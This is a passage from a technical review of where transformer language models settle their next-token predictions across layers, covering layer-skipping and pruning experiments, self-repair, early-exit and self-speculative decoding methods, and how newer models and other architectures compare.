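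To test the last stage, researchers ran a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network made the final distribution more concentrated than in the original model. A concentrated prediction can still be wrong, but scores on standard tests also improved when the repeated layers were 80% to 90% of the way through the model.

In the second stage, the model builds up information about the text but makes little progress on predicting the next token, so the prediction doesn't get closer to the output at every layer. However, Lad and colleagues measured this progress with the logit lens, which probably exaggerates the delay. They also caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

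### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

A layer can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the vector, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) separated these effects in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Most of their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

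They ran each problem twice, once normally and once with layer s skipped, and recorded the vectors both times. If u(l) is what a later layer l adds in the normal run and u′(l) is what it adds when layer s is missing, the effect of s on l is

‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖,

where the bars stand for the length of a vector. If a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) after the skip, the effect is 1/5, or 0.2. They measured the change in the output as the length of the difference between the two probability distributions. For example, going from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 is a change of 0.14.

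Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, but it changed the current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore hardly build on one another, and each seems to make its own adjustment to the output.

In a second experiment, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the top. So the first half computes most of what later tokens use from a given position, while the second half mainly works on that position's own prediction.

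Some decline with depth is inevitable in this second test. Skipping a layer at an earlier position can affect later tokens only through the attention sublayers above that layer, so skipping the last layer can't affect them at all. But a layer just past the middle still has nearly half the network above it, so the sharp drop at that depth isn't inevitable and reflects how these models work.

The test also keeps the text fixed. When a model generates text, the late layers help choose each token, which then becomes part of the input for every later token. Skipping these layers could therefore change the rest of an answer even if no later position used their vectors.

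Csordás and colleagues report each effect as the largest value they found over all tokens and problems, because some layers might matter only rarely. Even the largest effect on later tokens was small, which makes the lack of influence on them more convincing. The importance of late layers for the current prediction is less certain, because a high value could come from a single token.

### A change near the middle

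Other measurements on Llama 3.1 70B changed near mid-depth. The layers' updates became much shorter there relative to the length of the residual stream vector, then grew again in the last few layers. Before the middle, updates tended to point against that vector, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. After the middle, they tended to point along it and strengthen what was already there.

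The KL divergence between the logit lens's distribution and the final output also started to fall at around this depth, and the overlap between each layer's top five tokens and the final top five began to rise sharply. Both measurements depend on the untrained readout, but the change also appears at the same depth in the skipping experiments, which don't use a lens.

The pattern was similar in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, and somewhat weaker in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. The late layers of Qwen 3 32B also had little effect on later tokens, but its early layers seemed to collect information without building on one another's results, and the model started to combine information from different positions only at around layer 40.

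Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more layers. They averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers with more influence on later tokens. This average did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. For simple arithmetic, they replaced the vector at one token with an average vector. This affected the answer only when they did it in roughly the first half of the network, whichever token they chose, so later steps of a calculation did not appear to use deeper layers.

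They then trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the smaller 1.5B model. Each layer of the large model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the small one. They conclude that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps, though this test used only one pair of models.

Csordás and colleagues call it surprising, and apparently wasteful, that half of the layers only refine the probabilities. Yet among 132 open models, deeper ones tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. The pattern may also depend on training, since small transformers the researchers examined, which were trained from scratch on arithmetic, did use deeper layers for later steps. This effect was stronger in a model that runs the same layers repeatedly.

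### Removing whole blocks

If late updates are small, a developer might be able to delete many layers at once and get a cheaper model. Men and colleagues ranked layers by a score they call Block Influence:

BI(l) = 1 − average cosine similarity between h(l) and h(l+1).

A layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores near zero. The researchers deleted the lowest-scoring layers and did no further training. For a version of Llama 2 7B with compressed weights, the results depended heavily on the choice of test. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

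| Layers removed (of 32) | Perplexity | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.03 | 43.2% |
| 3 | 9.44 | 42.3% |
| 5 | 11.42 | 43.2% |
| 8 | 22.29 | 41.7% |
| 9 | 40.78 | 43.4% |

Removing nine layers left MMLU accuracy unchanged but made perplexity five times as high, an increase of about 2.3 bits of surprise per token. Removing a similar share of the layers from the uncompressed model cut its score on one-sentence news summaries from 19.4 to 0.67.

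A model's multiple-choice score can stay the same after pruning even when its predictions get much worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong answers 0.1. If pruning lowers the right answer's probability to 0.4 and raises each wrong answer's to 0.2, the model still picks the right answer, but that answer's surprisal rises from 0.5 to 1.3 bits.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, instead removed one continuous block of layers. For a given block length, they chose the block whose input and output vectors differed least in direction. They then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training on ordinary web text. MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat until they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B and 20% in the Qwen models, then dropped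 suddenly to chance.

The healed models' loss on web text rose slowly and steadily, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Llama 2 70B lost accuracy on both GSM8K and HellaSwag as soon as any layers were removed. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The test is multiple-choice, like MMLU, so format can't fully explain which abilities survive.

Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. They considered whether errors might instead build up over long answers, but the pruned model's MMLU accuracy also held up when it wrote out its reasoning first. This is fairly weak evidence, because the unpruned model scored only about 43% in that format, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so it had less accuracy to lose.

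Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors could not build up. Deleting a single layer near the middle could still reduce accuracy substantially. In Qwen 2.5 7B, deleting layer 23 made the model much more likely to leave brackets unbalanced when writing code. News summaries, by contrast, remained largely stable after most single deletions.

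Even retraining on the task itself did not fully restore the accuracy of models that had lost many layers. Shrestha and colleagues trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions written by the original model. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning, and Mistral 7B to 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

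Which layers seem unnecessary also depends on how researchers choose them. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues, who found that the pattern of redundancy in Llama and Qwen models can change substantially with the objective used to measure it. The pruning results therefore support only a limited claim, that a model can lose many of its later layers and still pass certain tests, even though its predictions change.

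### Why a missing layer may do little harm

The simplest explanation is that most updates are small compared with the residual stream vector they are added to. This is partly due to the architecture. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, the residual stream has length √l after l updates, and the cosine similarity between its states before and after the next update is √(l/(l+1)). The similarity is 0.71 after one update and 0.99 after fifty. Men and colleagues give a similar argument for models with random weights, so a low Block Influence score in a deep layer isn't necessarily something the model learned.

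Another possibility is that several layers supply the same information, so deleting them does no harm until none are left. That would fit the sudden collapse in MMLU accuracy. Some parts of a layer may also contribute very little. An attention sublayer has several heads, each of which computes its own weighted sum. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads that attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing them hardly changes accuracy.

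Later layers may also compensate for the missing one. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model using 1,209 factual prompts. They decoded each attention sublayer's output to see how much it added to the score of the model's top token. They then replaced that output with one from a different prompt, ran the rest of the model and measured how far the score fell.

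If nothing else changed, removing a sublayer that adds 2 points to the top token's score should lower that score by 2. When the removed sublayer was in the middle layers, later sublayers made up about 70% of the loss, so the score would fall by only about 0.6. Later attention sublayers made up part of the loss by adding more to the score than usual. Late feed-forward sublayers, which normally lower the top token's score, made up the rest by lowering it less. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The model was trained without randomly switching off layers or neurons, so it did not learn to compensate from that kind of training.

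The study replaced attention sublayers, not whole layers, and used only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that models of various families and sizes compensate for the loss of a single attention head on general text. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes raised the score above its original value.

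Some of that repair comes from the final normalization, which rescales the vector, and needs no response from later layers. Suppose the vector is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the score for "tea" is the first entry divided by the length, or 0.6. One head contributed (3, 2) to the vector. Without that head, the vector is (3, 6), with length about 6.7. Dividing by the old length of 10 would lower the score to 0.3, but the normalization divides by the new length, which gives about 0.45 and restores half of the loss.

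Compensation probably explains less in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping a layer hardly changed what later layers added. It could still play a part, because a small change to a long vector can have a large effect on one token's score.

Each explanation is compatible with smooth convergence, but a tolerance for missing layers doesn't prove that predictions converge smoothly. If each of ten layers adds 0.5 to the score of "tea" relative to "coffee", the probability of "tea" rises gradually to 99.3%, and deleting any one layer lowers it only to 98.9%. By contrast, the ten tokens described earlier each jump to their final prediction at a different layer. If deleting a layer spoils only the prediction that would have jumped there, nine of the ten survive any single deletion. This 90% agreement is well within the range that Lad and colleagues found, even though every prediction changes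 abruptly. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by checking which tokens' predictions change when a layer is deleted. Under gradual convergence, these would mostly be predictions where the top scores were nearly tied, rather than those that normally settle at that layer.

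## Can a model stop early and keep its answer?

Deleting a layer removes it for every token, even though predictions for different tokens settle at different depths. With early exit, the number of layers run can vary by token. The model decodes the vector after a layer and applies a confidence rule to the prediction. If the prediction passes, the model outputs the token and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise, it runs the next layer and checks again.

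The rule can't wait for the final output, so it has to rely on other signs that the prediction is finished.

### Rules for stopping

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) compared three rules for when to stop in a method called CALM. Each rule gives a score, and the model stops when the score reaches a threshold.

- The top-two gap is the difference between the layer's two highest probabilities.
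- The hidden-state rule takes the cosine similarity between the vectors after this layer and the one before, so a vector that has almost stopped turning gets a high score.
- The exit classifier is a small linear classifier, trained to predict from the vector whether the layer's top token matches the final one.

They tested the rules on T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and an eight-layer decoder that writes the output. On news summaries, with a strict limit on how far the text could change, the top-two gap rule used an average of 5.73 decoder layers per token, the classifier used 7.16, and the hidden-state rule used all eight. High similarity between successive hidden states is weak evidence that the prediction is finished, because most updates are small compared with the residual stream.

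Computing the top-two gap takes extra computation, because the model has to apply the unembedding at every layer it checks. On the summaries, this increased the total arithmetic even though fewer layers ran. The method still saved time, since the next layer can start while the model computes the gap.

None of these scores measures agreement with the final layer, so a model can stop too early. A layer that has used only the words "cup of" may give "tea" a probability of 0.9 and pass a threshold of 0.8, although later layers would use the rest of the text and predict "coffee". A model can also waste computation by continuing after its prediction has settled. If the final probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a layer that already has this distribution has a KL divergence of zero from the final layer, but the gap between its top two probabilities is only 0.05, so the model runs more layers.

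Wen and Feng (2026), in *SpecBound*, found the first kind of error when they decoded a sample blog post layer by layer. Early layers were sometimes highly confident in wrong tokens, even though each layer had its own trained unembedding. To reduce this confidence, they divide the scores at layer l of L by a temperature of 1 + 0.2 · (1 − l/L), which has the most effect in the early layers. With two candidate words, a probability of 0.90 at layer 8 of 32 becomes 0.87. The temperature lowers confidence in right and wrong predictions alike, so it makes both kinds of early exit rarer.

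### Keys and values that were never computed

Stopping early also causes a problem for later tokens. In each attention sublayer, the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, from the current state at each position. When it processes a later position, it uses the keys to set a weight for each earlier position, then adds up the values with those weights. The model keeps the keys and values in a cache. If a token exits after layer 10 of 32, the cache has no key or value for it in layers 11 to 32, so a later token that runs to layer 20 needs entries from layers 11 to 20 that were never computed.

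Developers have tried several remedies:

- **Copying the state.** The model feeds the exit vector into the key and value computations of every skipped layer. According to *An Efficient Inference Framework for Early-exit Large Language Models* (2024), this takes only one matrix multiplication per layer.
- **Recomputing.** *EE-LLM* (2023) keeps a list of recent tokens with missing entries and runs them through the deeper layers together with the current token. The entries are exact, but the skipped computation gets done after all.
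- **Masking.** Later tokens ignore any position that has no entry at the current layer.
- **Restricting the exits.** No token may exit at a deeper layer than the token before it, so the entries it needs always exist.

Copying the exit layer's vector to the skipped layers can leave summary quality almost unchanged. Schuster and colleagues tested this with an oracle that stops at the first layer whose top token matches the full model's final answer. The oracle used an average of 1.53 of the eight layers, and the summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, against 38.32 for the full model. But each skipped layer has to compute its own keys and values from the copied vector. When the researchers copied the exit layer's keys and values directly, the score dropped to 23.02.

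1.53 layers is a lower limit that no practical rule is likely to reach, because the oracle also stops when an early layer's prediction is right by chance. This happens often with function words such as "the".

Shen and Zou (2026) estimated in *River-LLM* that early exit could make Llama 3.2 1B 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy, if repairing the cache and deciding when to stop took no time. None of the four remedies came close to this estimate in practice. With masking, for example, tokens had to run through more layers to make up for the lost information.

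Their solution sends each exiting token through copies of the remaining layers with 4-bit weights, which run faster and still fill the cache. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B ran 1.78 times as fast, and its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%. With 4-bit weights in every layer, it ran 1.88 times as fast, with an accuracy of 69.8%. So the method's advantage comes from keeping full precision in the first few layers. The result doesn't show that a model can do without the later layers, since every token still passes through an approximation of them.

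### Training a model to exit early

An early exit from an unmodified model tests whether its predictions have already converged. If developers first train the model to predict well at every layer, a successful exit shows only that training can make predictions converge early. The best-known early results come from models trained this way.

Elbayad, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Depth-Adaptive Transformer*, trained translation models with six decoder layers and an output classifier after each one. The training loss averaged the errors of all six classifiers. They also trained a small classifier after each layer to determine when to stop. On German–English translation, the model used an average of 1.42 decoder layers per token, 76% fewer than the full six. It scored 34.73 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 34.8 for a standard six-layer model.

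Much of that saving was possible because the task needed few layers. A separate standard model with only one decoder layer scored 33.7. On a much larger English–French dataset, the best method needed an average of 2.40 layers to match the standard model.

The researchers also tried to prepare the model for missing states by training it with randomly chosen exits and copied vectors. The resulting model did slightly worse than one trained normally, with every position running every layer, even when the test also used random exits. They suspect that residual connections already make the model tolerant of copied states, because these connections carry features from lower layers upward.

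CALM uses a similar training loss but gives later layers more weight. Its main addition is a statistical guarantee about the whole output. The user chooses a tolerance δ for the average difference between the early-exit text and the full model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Start with a very strict exit threshold, run the model on n calibration prompts and record the average difference, E.
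2. If E is below δ, compute p = exp(−2n(δ − E)²). This is an upper limit on the chance of seeing an average as low as E if the true average were above δ.
3. If p is at most 0.05, accept the threshold and try a slightly looser one. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

For example, if δ is 0.1 and E is 0.05, then 600 prompts give p = 0.0498, and the threshold just passes. With 200 prompts, p is 0.37 and the threshold fails, although the measured difference is the same. Schuster and colleagues used a somewhat tighter formula in practice. The fixed order of testing prevents a threshold from passing by chance just because the researchers tried many.

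The method guarantees that at least 95% of calibrations will produce a threshold whose true average difference is within δ. This guarantee holds only for new prompts from the same source as the calibration prompts, and any single answer can still differ greatly. At δ = 0.1, using the top-two gap made summarization 1.41 times as fast and translation 2.01 times as fast. At δ = 0.25, summarization was 2.57 times as fast and translation 2.83 times as fast.

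Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) brought trained exits to the Llama models in *LayerSkip* by making two changes to training. The first, layer dropout, randomly skips layers. In their Llama 2 7B experiment, the chance of skipping rose from zero at the first layer to 10% at the last, so the model learned to depend less on its late layers. The second, an exit loss, trains intermediate layers to predict the next token through the model's own unembedding, which all layers share. Applying this loss to every layer at every step slowed training and made the last layer less accurate, so they applied it to a different subset of layers at each step.

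They trained Llama 2 7B on another 52 billion tokens and compared its results at layer 16 of 32 with those at the last layer.

| Llama 2 7B | Original, layer 16 | LayerSkip, layer 16 | Original, last layer | LayerSkip, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 1900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| MMLU accuracy | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Natural Questions accuracy | 0.06% | 4.1% | 25.1% | 23.2% |

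The drop in perplexity from 1900 to 8.12 overstates how much earlier the model finishes its computation, because the original model's figure comes from the untrained readout, whose errors the exit loss corrects. On the open-ended questions in Natural Questions, accuracy at layer 16 was less than a fifth of the last layer's even after training, which shows that much of the computation still happens in the second half of the model.

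The training can also reduce accuracy more in newer models. Llama 3 8B's MMLU accuracy at the last layer fell from 66.5% to 60.5%, even though Elhoushi and colleagues trained it on eight times as many tokens.

### Small errors over a long answer

MMLU scores fall less than scores on open-ended questions when the model stops at layer 16, partly because each MMLU answer requires only one token. In a longer answer, one wrong token can lead to others.

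If an early exit changes 1% of tokens, independently of one another, a 300-token answer has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of being unchanged. If it changes 0.1% of tokens, the chance is 74%. Shen and Zou report that their method matched the full Llama 3.2 1B on 98.03% of next tokens in GSM8K. By the same calculation, only about 14% of 100-token answers would be unchanged.

Yet accuracy fell only from 33.5% to 29.3%, so most of the changed answers must have been as good as before. Schuster and colleagues' example is "the concert was wonderful and long", which means the same with the two adjectives swapped. Per-token agreement therefore overstates the damage when many wordings are acceptable, but in a calculation a single wrong digit can make everything after it wrong.

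Schuster and colleagues also found that replacing one token of a summary with the model's tenth-ranked candidate changed the final text more when the replacement came early. They therefore designed a threshold that starts high and falls as the answer gets longer. With a base setting of 0.8, it falls from 0.82 at the first token to about 0.72 at the end of the longest allowed output.

### Drafting with some layers and checking with all of them

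Self-speculative decoding avoids these errors by using early predictions only as drafts. In LayerSkip, it works like this:

1. The first layers draft several tokens, one after another, by exiting early each time.
2. The remaining layers process all the drafted positions together, which gives the full model's choice at each.
3. The model keeps the drafts up to the first mismatch, puts its own choice there, discards the rest and starts a new draft.

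With greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its top token, the result is the same text the full model would have produced. When the model samples instead, a modified acceptance rule preserves the full model's probabilities. Checking also fills the cache, since every accepted token has passed through all the layers.

The method saves time because checking four tokens together takes about as long as producing one. When a model generates text for a single user, much of the time goes to loading weights from memory, and one load can serve several positions. A server that handles many requests at once has less idle capacity for these checks.

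Suppose a 32-layer model drafts four tokens with its first eight layers. Drafting takes 4 · 8 = 32 layer passes and checking takes another 24, or 56 in total. If each draft has a 50% chance of being right, given that the ones before it were right, a round yields an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 tokens. Ordinary decoding would need 1.875 · 32 = 60 passes to produce the same text, so the method is about 7% faster. With a 70% chance it is 45% faster, and below about 45% it is slower.

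Wen and Feng derive a similar formula, but theirs predicts smaller gains because it counts only accepted drafts and leaves out the token that the check supplies. The acceptance rate is better evidence than a speedup that most predictions had settled by the exit layer, because a speedup can occur even when most had not.

Elhoushi and colleagues report speedups of 1.34 to 2.16 times, depending on the model and task. The checked text matches the retrained model's output, which differs slightly from the original model's. Llama 3 8B, for example, lost accuracy when it was retrained.

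### Systems that leave the model's weights alone

Elhoushi and colleagues examined the original Llama 1 7B, without retraining it, on one programming prompt. On average, the model's final choice of token first became its top prediction after 23.45 of the 32 layers. Even a perfect rule for when to stop, if it required no computation itself, would therefore save only about a quarter of the computation.

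In *SpecEE*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a working system that stops at a similar depth. A small draft model generates four candidate tokens, and a trained predictor takes as input how the large model's scores for those four change from layer to layer. When the predictor signals an exit, the system computes that layer's scores for the whole vocabulary and stops only if the top token is one of the four. Llama 2 7B used between 22 and 24 of its 32 layers on average across seven tests. Its MMLU accuracy fell slightly, from 45.3% to 44.6%, but its perplexity on one set of conversations rose from 6.49 to 8.44.

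Early exit gave a modest gain in speed. Xu and colleagues report a speedup of 2.25 times over a standard implementation, but the version they tested also uses EAGLE, an existing method that drafts tokens with a small separate model. Adding early exit made Llama 2 7B 1.05 times as fast as it was with EAGLE alone.

*CLaSp* (2025) needs no training. It drafts by skipping layers in the middle of the network, then checks the drafts with the full model. It uses the full model's vectors at every layer, which it gets from these checks, to find the combination of layers to skip next that best preserves the vector's direction. For Llama 3 70B, skipping 44 of the 80 layers worked best. With greedy decoding, the overall speedup was 1.67× for the 70B model and 1.24× for the 8B model. With sampling, it was 1.50× and 1.08×. All of these tests ran one request at a time.

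According to *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026), a careless choice of layers to skip makes drafts worse, and the extra rounds of checking cancel the saving. *ConfLayers* (2026), a more recent method that also needs no training, chooses which layers to skip by the confidence of intermediate predictions.

| System | What developers train | Speedup over ordinary decoding | Same output as the original model? |
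|---|---|---|---|
| LayerSkip (Elhoushi and colleagues) | The whole model | 1.34–2.16 | No, it matches the retrained model |
| SpecEE (Xu and colleagues) | Small exit predictors | 1.27 for Llama 2 7B on an A100, without EAGLE | Not always |
| *CLaSp* | Nothing | 1.24 (8B) and 1.67 (70B), greedy | Yes |
| SpecBound (Wen and Feng) | An unembedding for each layer | 1.9–2.2 for Vicuna 7B and 13B and CodeLlama 7B | Yes |
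| River-LLM (Shen and Zou) | Nothing, but it adds 4-bit copies of layers | 1.53–2.16 | Not always |

These speedups come from different models, tasks and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Most of the models date from 2023 or 2024, and Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) find in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* that newer unmodified models leave even less room for early exit.

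The systems also test different things. CLaSp skips some layers but still runs the last ones, so we can learn little from its success about whether a prediction had settled halfway through. SpecEE does stop early, but its predictor relies on a change that looks abrupt. When the final token was among the four candidates, its probability tended to jump at a particular layer while the others stayed low. Xu and colleagues call this a "probability shift". Their untrained readout may exaggerate the jump, but a sudden jump gives an exit rule a clear signal to stop.

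## Do newer models and other architectures converge as early?

Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia, and Llama models released by 2024. Wei and colleagues compared 19 models from 2023 to 2025, including three adapted for early exit, and concluded that newer generations leave less room for stopping early. In their data, that room clearly shrinks from Llama 2 to Llama 3, but the general trend is much less certain.

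### Scoring a model's layers against its last

Wei and colleagues used 100 prompts from each of four tests: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and HumanEval (programming). They compared every layer with the last one in three ways:

- **Hidden states:** the cosine similarity between the two residual stream vectors.
- **Logits:** the cosine similarity between the two sets of vocabulary scores, decoded with the model's own unembedding.
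- **Top-10 sets:** the overlap between the ten highest-ranked tokens.

In Llama 2 7B, similarity to the last layer rose early and fairly smoothly. In Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models, it stayed low for most of the network, then rose sharply near the end. The curves for Qwen3-8B looked similar on all four tests, so the pattern seems to depend more on the model than on the text.

To summarize a model in one number, the researchers gave each layer l of L the score

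A(l) = s(l)^α · ((L − l)/L)^(1 − α).

Here s(l) is the logit similarity rescaled from 0 to 1, (L − l)/L is the share of layers skipped by exiting at layer l, and α sets the balance between them. The model's early-exit adaptability score is the average of A(l) over all layers before the last.

These scores fall in a narrow range. Suppose α is 0.5 and a cosine of S is rescaled to (S + 1)/2. A 32-layer model whose logits match the final ones from the first layer onward then scores 0.67. If the cosine rises linearly from 0 to 1, the score is 0.56. If the cosine is zero at every layer before the last, the score is still 0.47, because a cosine of zero is rescaled to 0.5.

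### An exit rule that knows the answer

Wei and colleagues also tested how many layers a model could skip if the true similarities were known in advance. For each token, they ran the whole model and found the first layer whose logit similarity reached a threshold. They added that layer's top token to the answer and continued. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by at most about five percentage points.

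| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K | Adaptability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24% → 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

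Llama 2 7B skipped an average of 1.5 of its 32 layers on MMLU. Llama 3 8B skipped the equivalent of one layer for every 17 tokens.

Wei and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on conventional early exit, but other systems have done better. SpecEE, for example, skipped at least a quarter of Llama 2 7B's layers with little loss of accuracy on MMLU. The oracle decides when to stop by how similar the logits are, without checking whether the top token is right. If it stopped wherever a layer's top token matched the final one, it would reproduce the full model's text exactly. A similarity threshold strict enough to prevent wrong tokens can also prevent many harmless exits.

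Cosine similarity between logits can also be misleading, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine but not the probabilities. In the three-word example, the final logits for "tea", "coffee" and "water" are 1.95, 0.69 and 0. A layer that swaps the logits for "tea" and "coffee" has a cosine similarity of 0.63 to the final output and a KL divergence of 0.90 bits. Adding 10 to every logit at both layers raises the cosine to 0.996, but the KL divergence stays the same and the layer still predicts "coffee" instead of "tea".

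### Is there a downward trend?

The Llama models support the claim of a decline, since the score fell from 0.52 for Llama 2 7B to 0.46 for Llama 3 8B and was 0.47 for Llama 4 Scout. But the score rose across the Qwen models, from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B.

Among models not adapted for early exit, the seven from 2024 average 0.44 and the seven from 2025 average 0.47. The 2025 average is still 0.45 without GPT-OSS-20B, which has the highest score. The apparent decline therefore depends heavily on Llama 2 7B, the only unmodified transformer from 2023 in the comparison.

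GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than even two models trained for early exit: a LayerSkip version of Llama 3 8B (0.54) and a 7-billion-parameter EE-LLM model (0.56). GPT-OSS-20B's logit similarity was high at every layer, but its set of top-10 tokens kept changing. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model's overall distribution settles early and that later layers reorder a few close candidates.

Hu found that most of this model's top tokens settle only in the last quarter of the layers, which makes that reading doubtful. Both results could be explained by close candidates or by a large component that the logits share at every layer, like the added 10 in the example. The oracle test does show that GPT-OSS-20B could skip more layers than the others, although it also lost the most accuracy on MMLU.

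All these comparisons use an untrained readout, so the late rise in Llama 3 may reflect a change of coordinates rather than a prediction that forms later. Either explanation makes early exit without a trained decoder harder.

### Training pushes the rise toward the end

Longer training may explain part of the difference between Llama generations. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Wei and colleagues found a change over the course of training in Pythia 12B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout the process. Early in training, similarity to the last layer rose almost in a straight line with depth. By the end, it instead stayed low through a long stretch of the middle layers.

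This doesn't necessarily mean that early exit becomes less useful as training continues. A barely trained model may make similar predictions at every layer because its later layers haven't yet learned to add much.

Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions seems to delay convergence further. Wei and colleagues found that logits aligned later in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B than in the base version. *The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) found the same difference in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models stayed farther from their final predictions until later in the network with both untrained and tuned readouts, so a change of coordinates is unlikely to explain the whole delay.

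Zhou then swapped the late feed-forward sublayers between the two models in each pair while keeping the preceding text the same. Putting the instruction-tuned sublayers into the base model raised its KL divergence in the late layers by 0.49 bits. The reverse swap lowered the instruction-tuned model's divergence by 0.74 bits. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, so the delay depends on what these sublayers learned.

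However, much of the late layers' effect depends on changes that fine-tuning made earlier in the network. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) swapped the late layers between the base and instruction-tuned models in five such pairs. The instruction-tuned late layers raised the paper's output measure by 0.76 logits when they followed the base model's early layers, and by 2.44 when they followed the instruction-tuned ones.

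### Larger models, experts and state-space models

Wei and colleagues' score usually increased with model size within the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families. They suggest that larger models have more redundant layers, which fits Csordás and colleagues' view that deeper models spread similar computations over more steps. However, a higher score doesn't show which layers are redundant.

Wei and colleagues compared three architectures, using one model of each. Qwen3-8B is a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward sublayer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Mamba-Codestral-7B is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a fixed-size memory updated with each token. The dense model's logit similarity rose most gradually. Wei and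 colleagues judged the state-space model least suited to early exit.

Their other scores don't support such a firm ranking. GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, scored highest. The 7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model scored 0.48, above Llama 3 8B and several other transformers. With one model per type, differences in training could easily explain the result.

State-space models also look much more like transformers under a tuned lens than under the logit lens. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained lenses for three Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and for RWKV-v4 3B, which also reads text without standard attention. Perplexity fell at every successive layer, as in transformers. Under the logit lens, Mamba's early layers did much worse than RWKV's, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Mamba using the same matrix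 to embed and decode tokens, as GPT-2 does.

### Tuned lenses on Qwen 3

There are still few tuned-lens results for recent transformers. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) trained lenses for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which both have 36 layers. The 4B model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding (weight tying), while the 8B model uses two separate matrices.

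At the input layer, the KL divergence to the final output was about 25 bits in the 4B model and 12 bits in the 8B model. The two models' curves began to converge at around layer 10. In both models, the divergence rose again in the last few layers.

Lopardo and colleagues found the same early difference between tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B (9.2 versus 7.0 bits at the input) and between GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia 2.8B (about 17 versus 7 bits). They conclude that tying makes the first layers less effective. About 70% of the gradient reaching OLMo's shared matrix during training came from its use in the output, so training mainly shapes the matrix to decode tokens rather than to represent them for the first layer.

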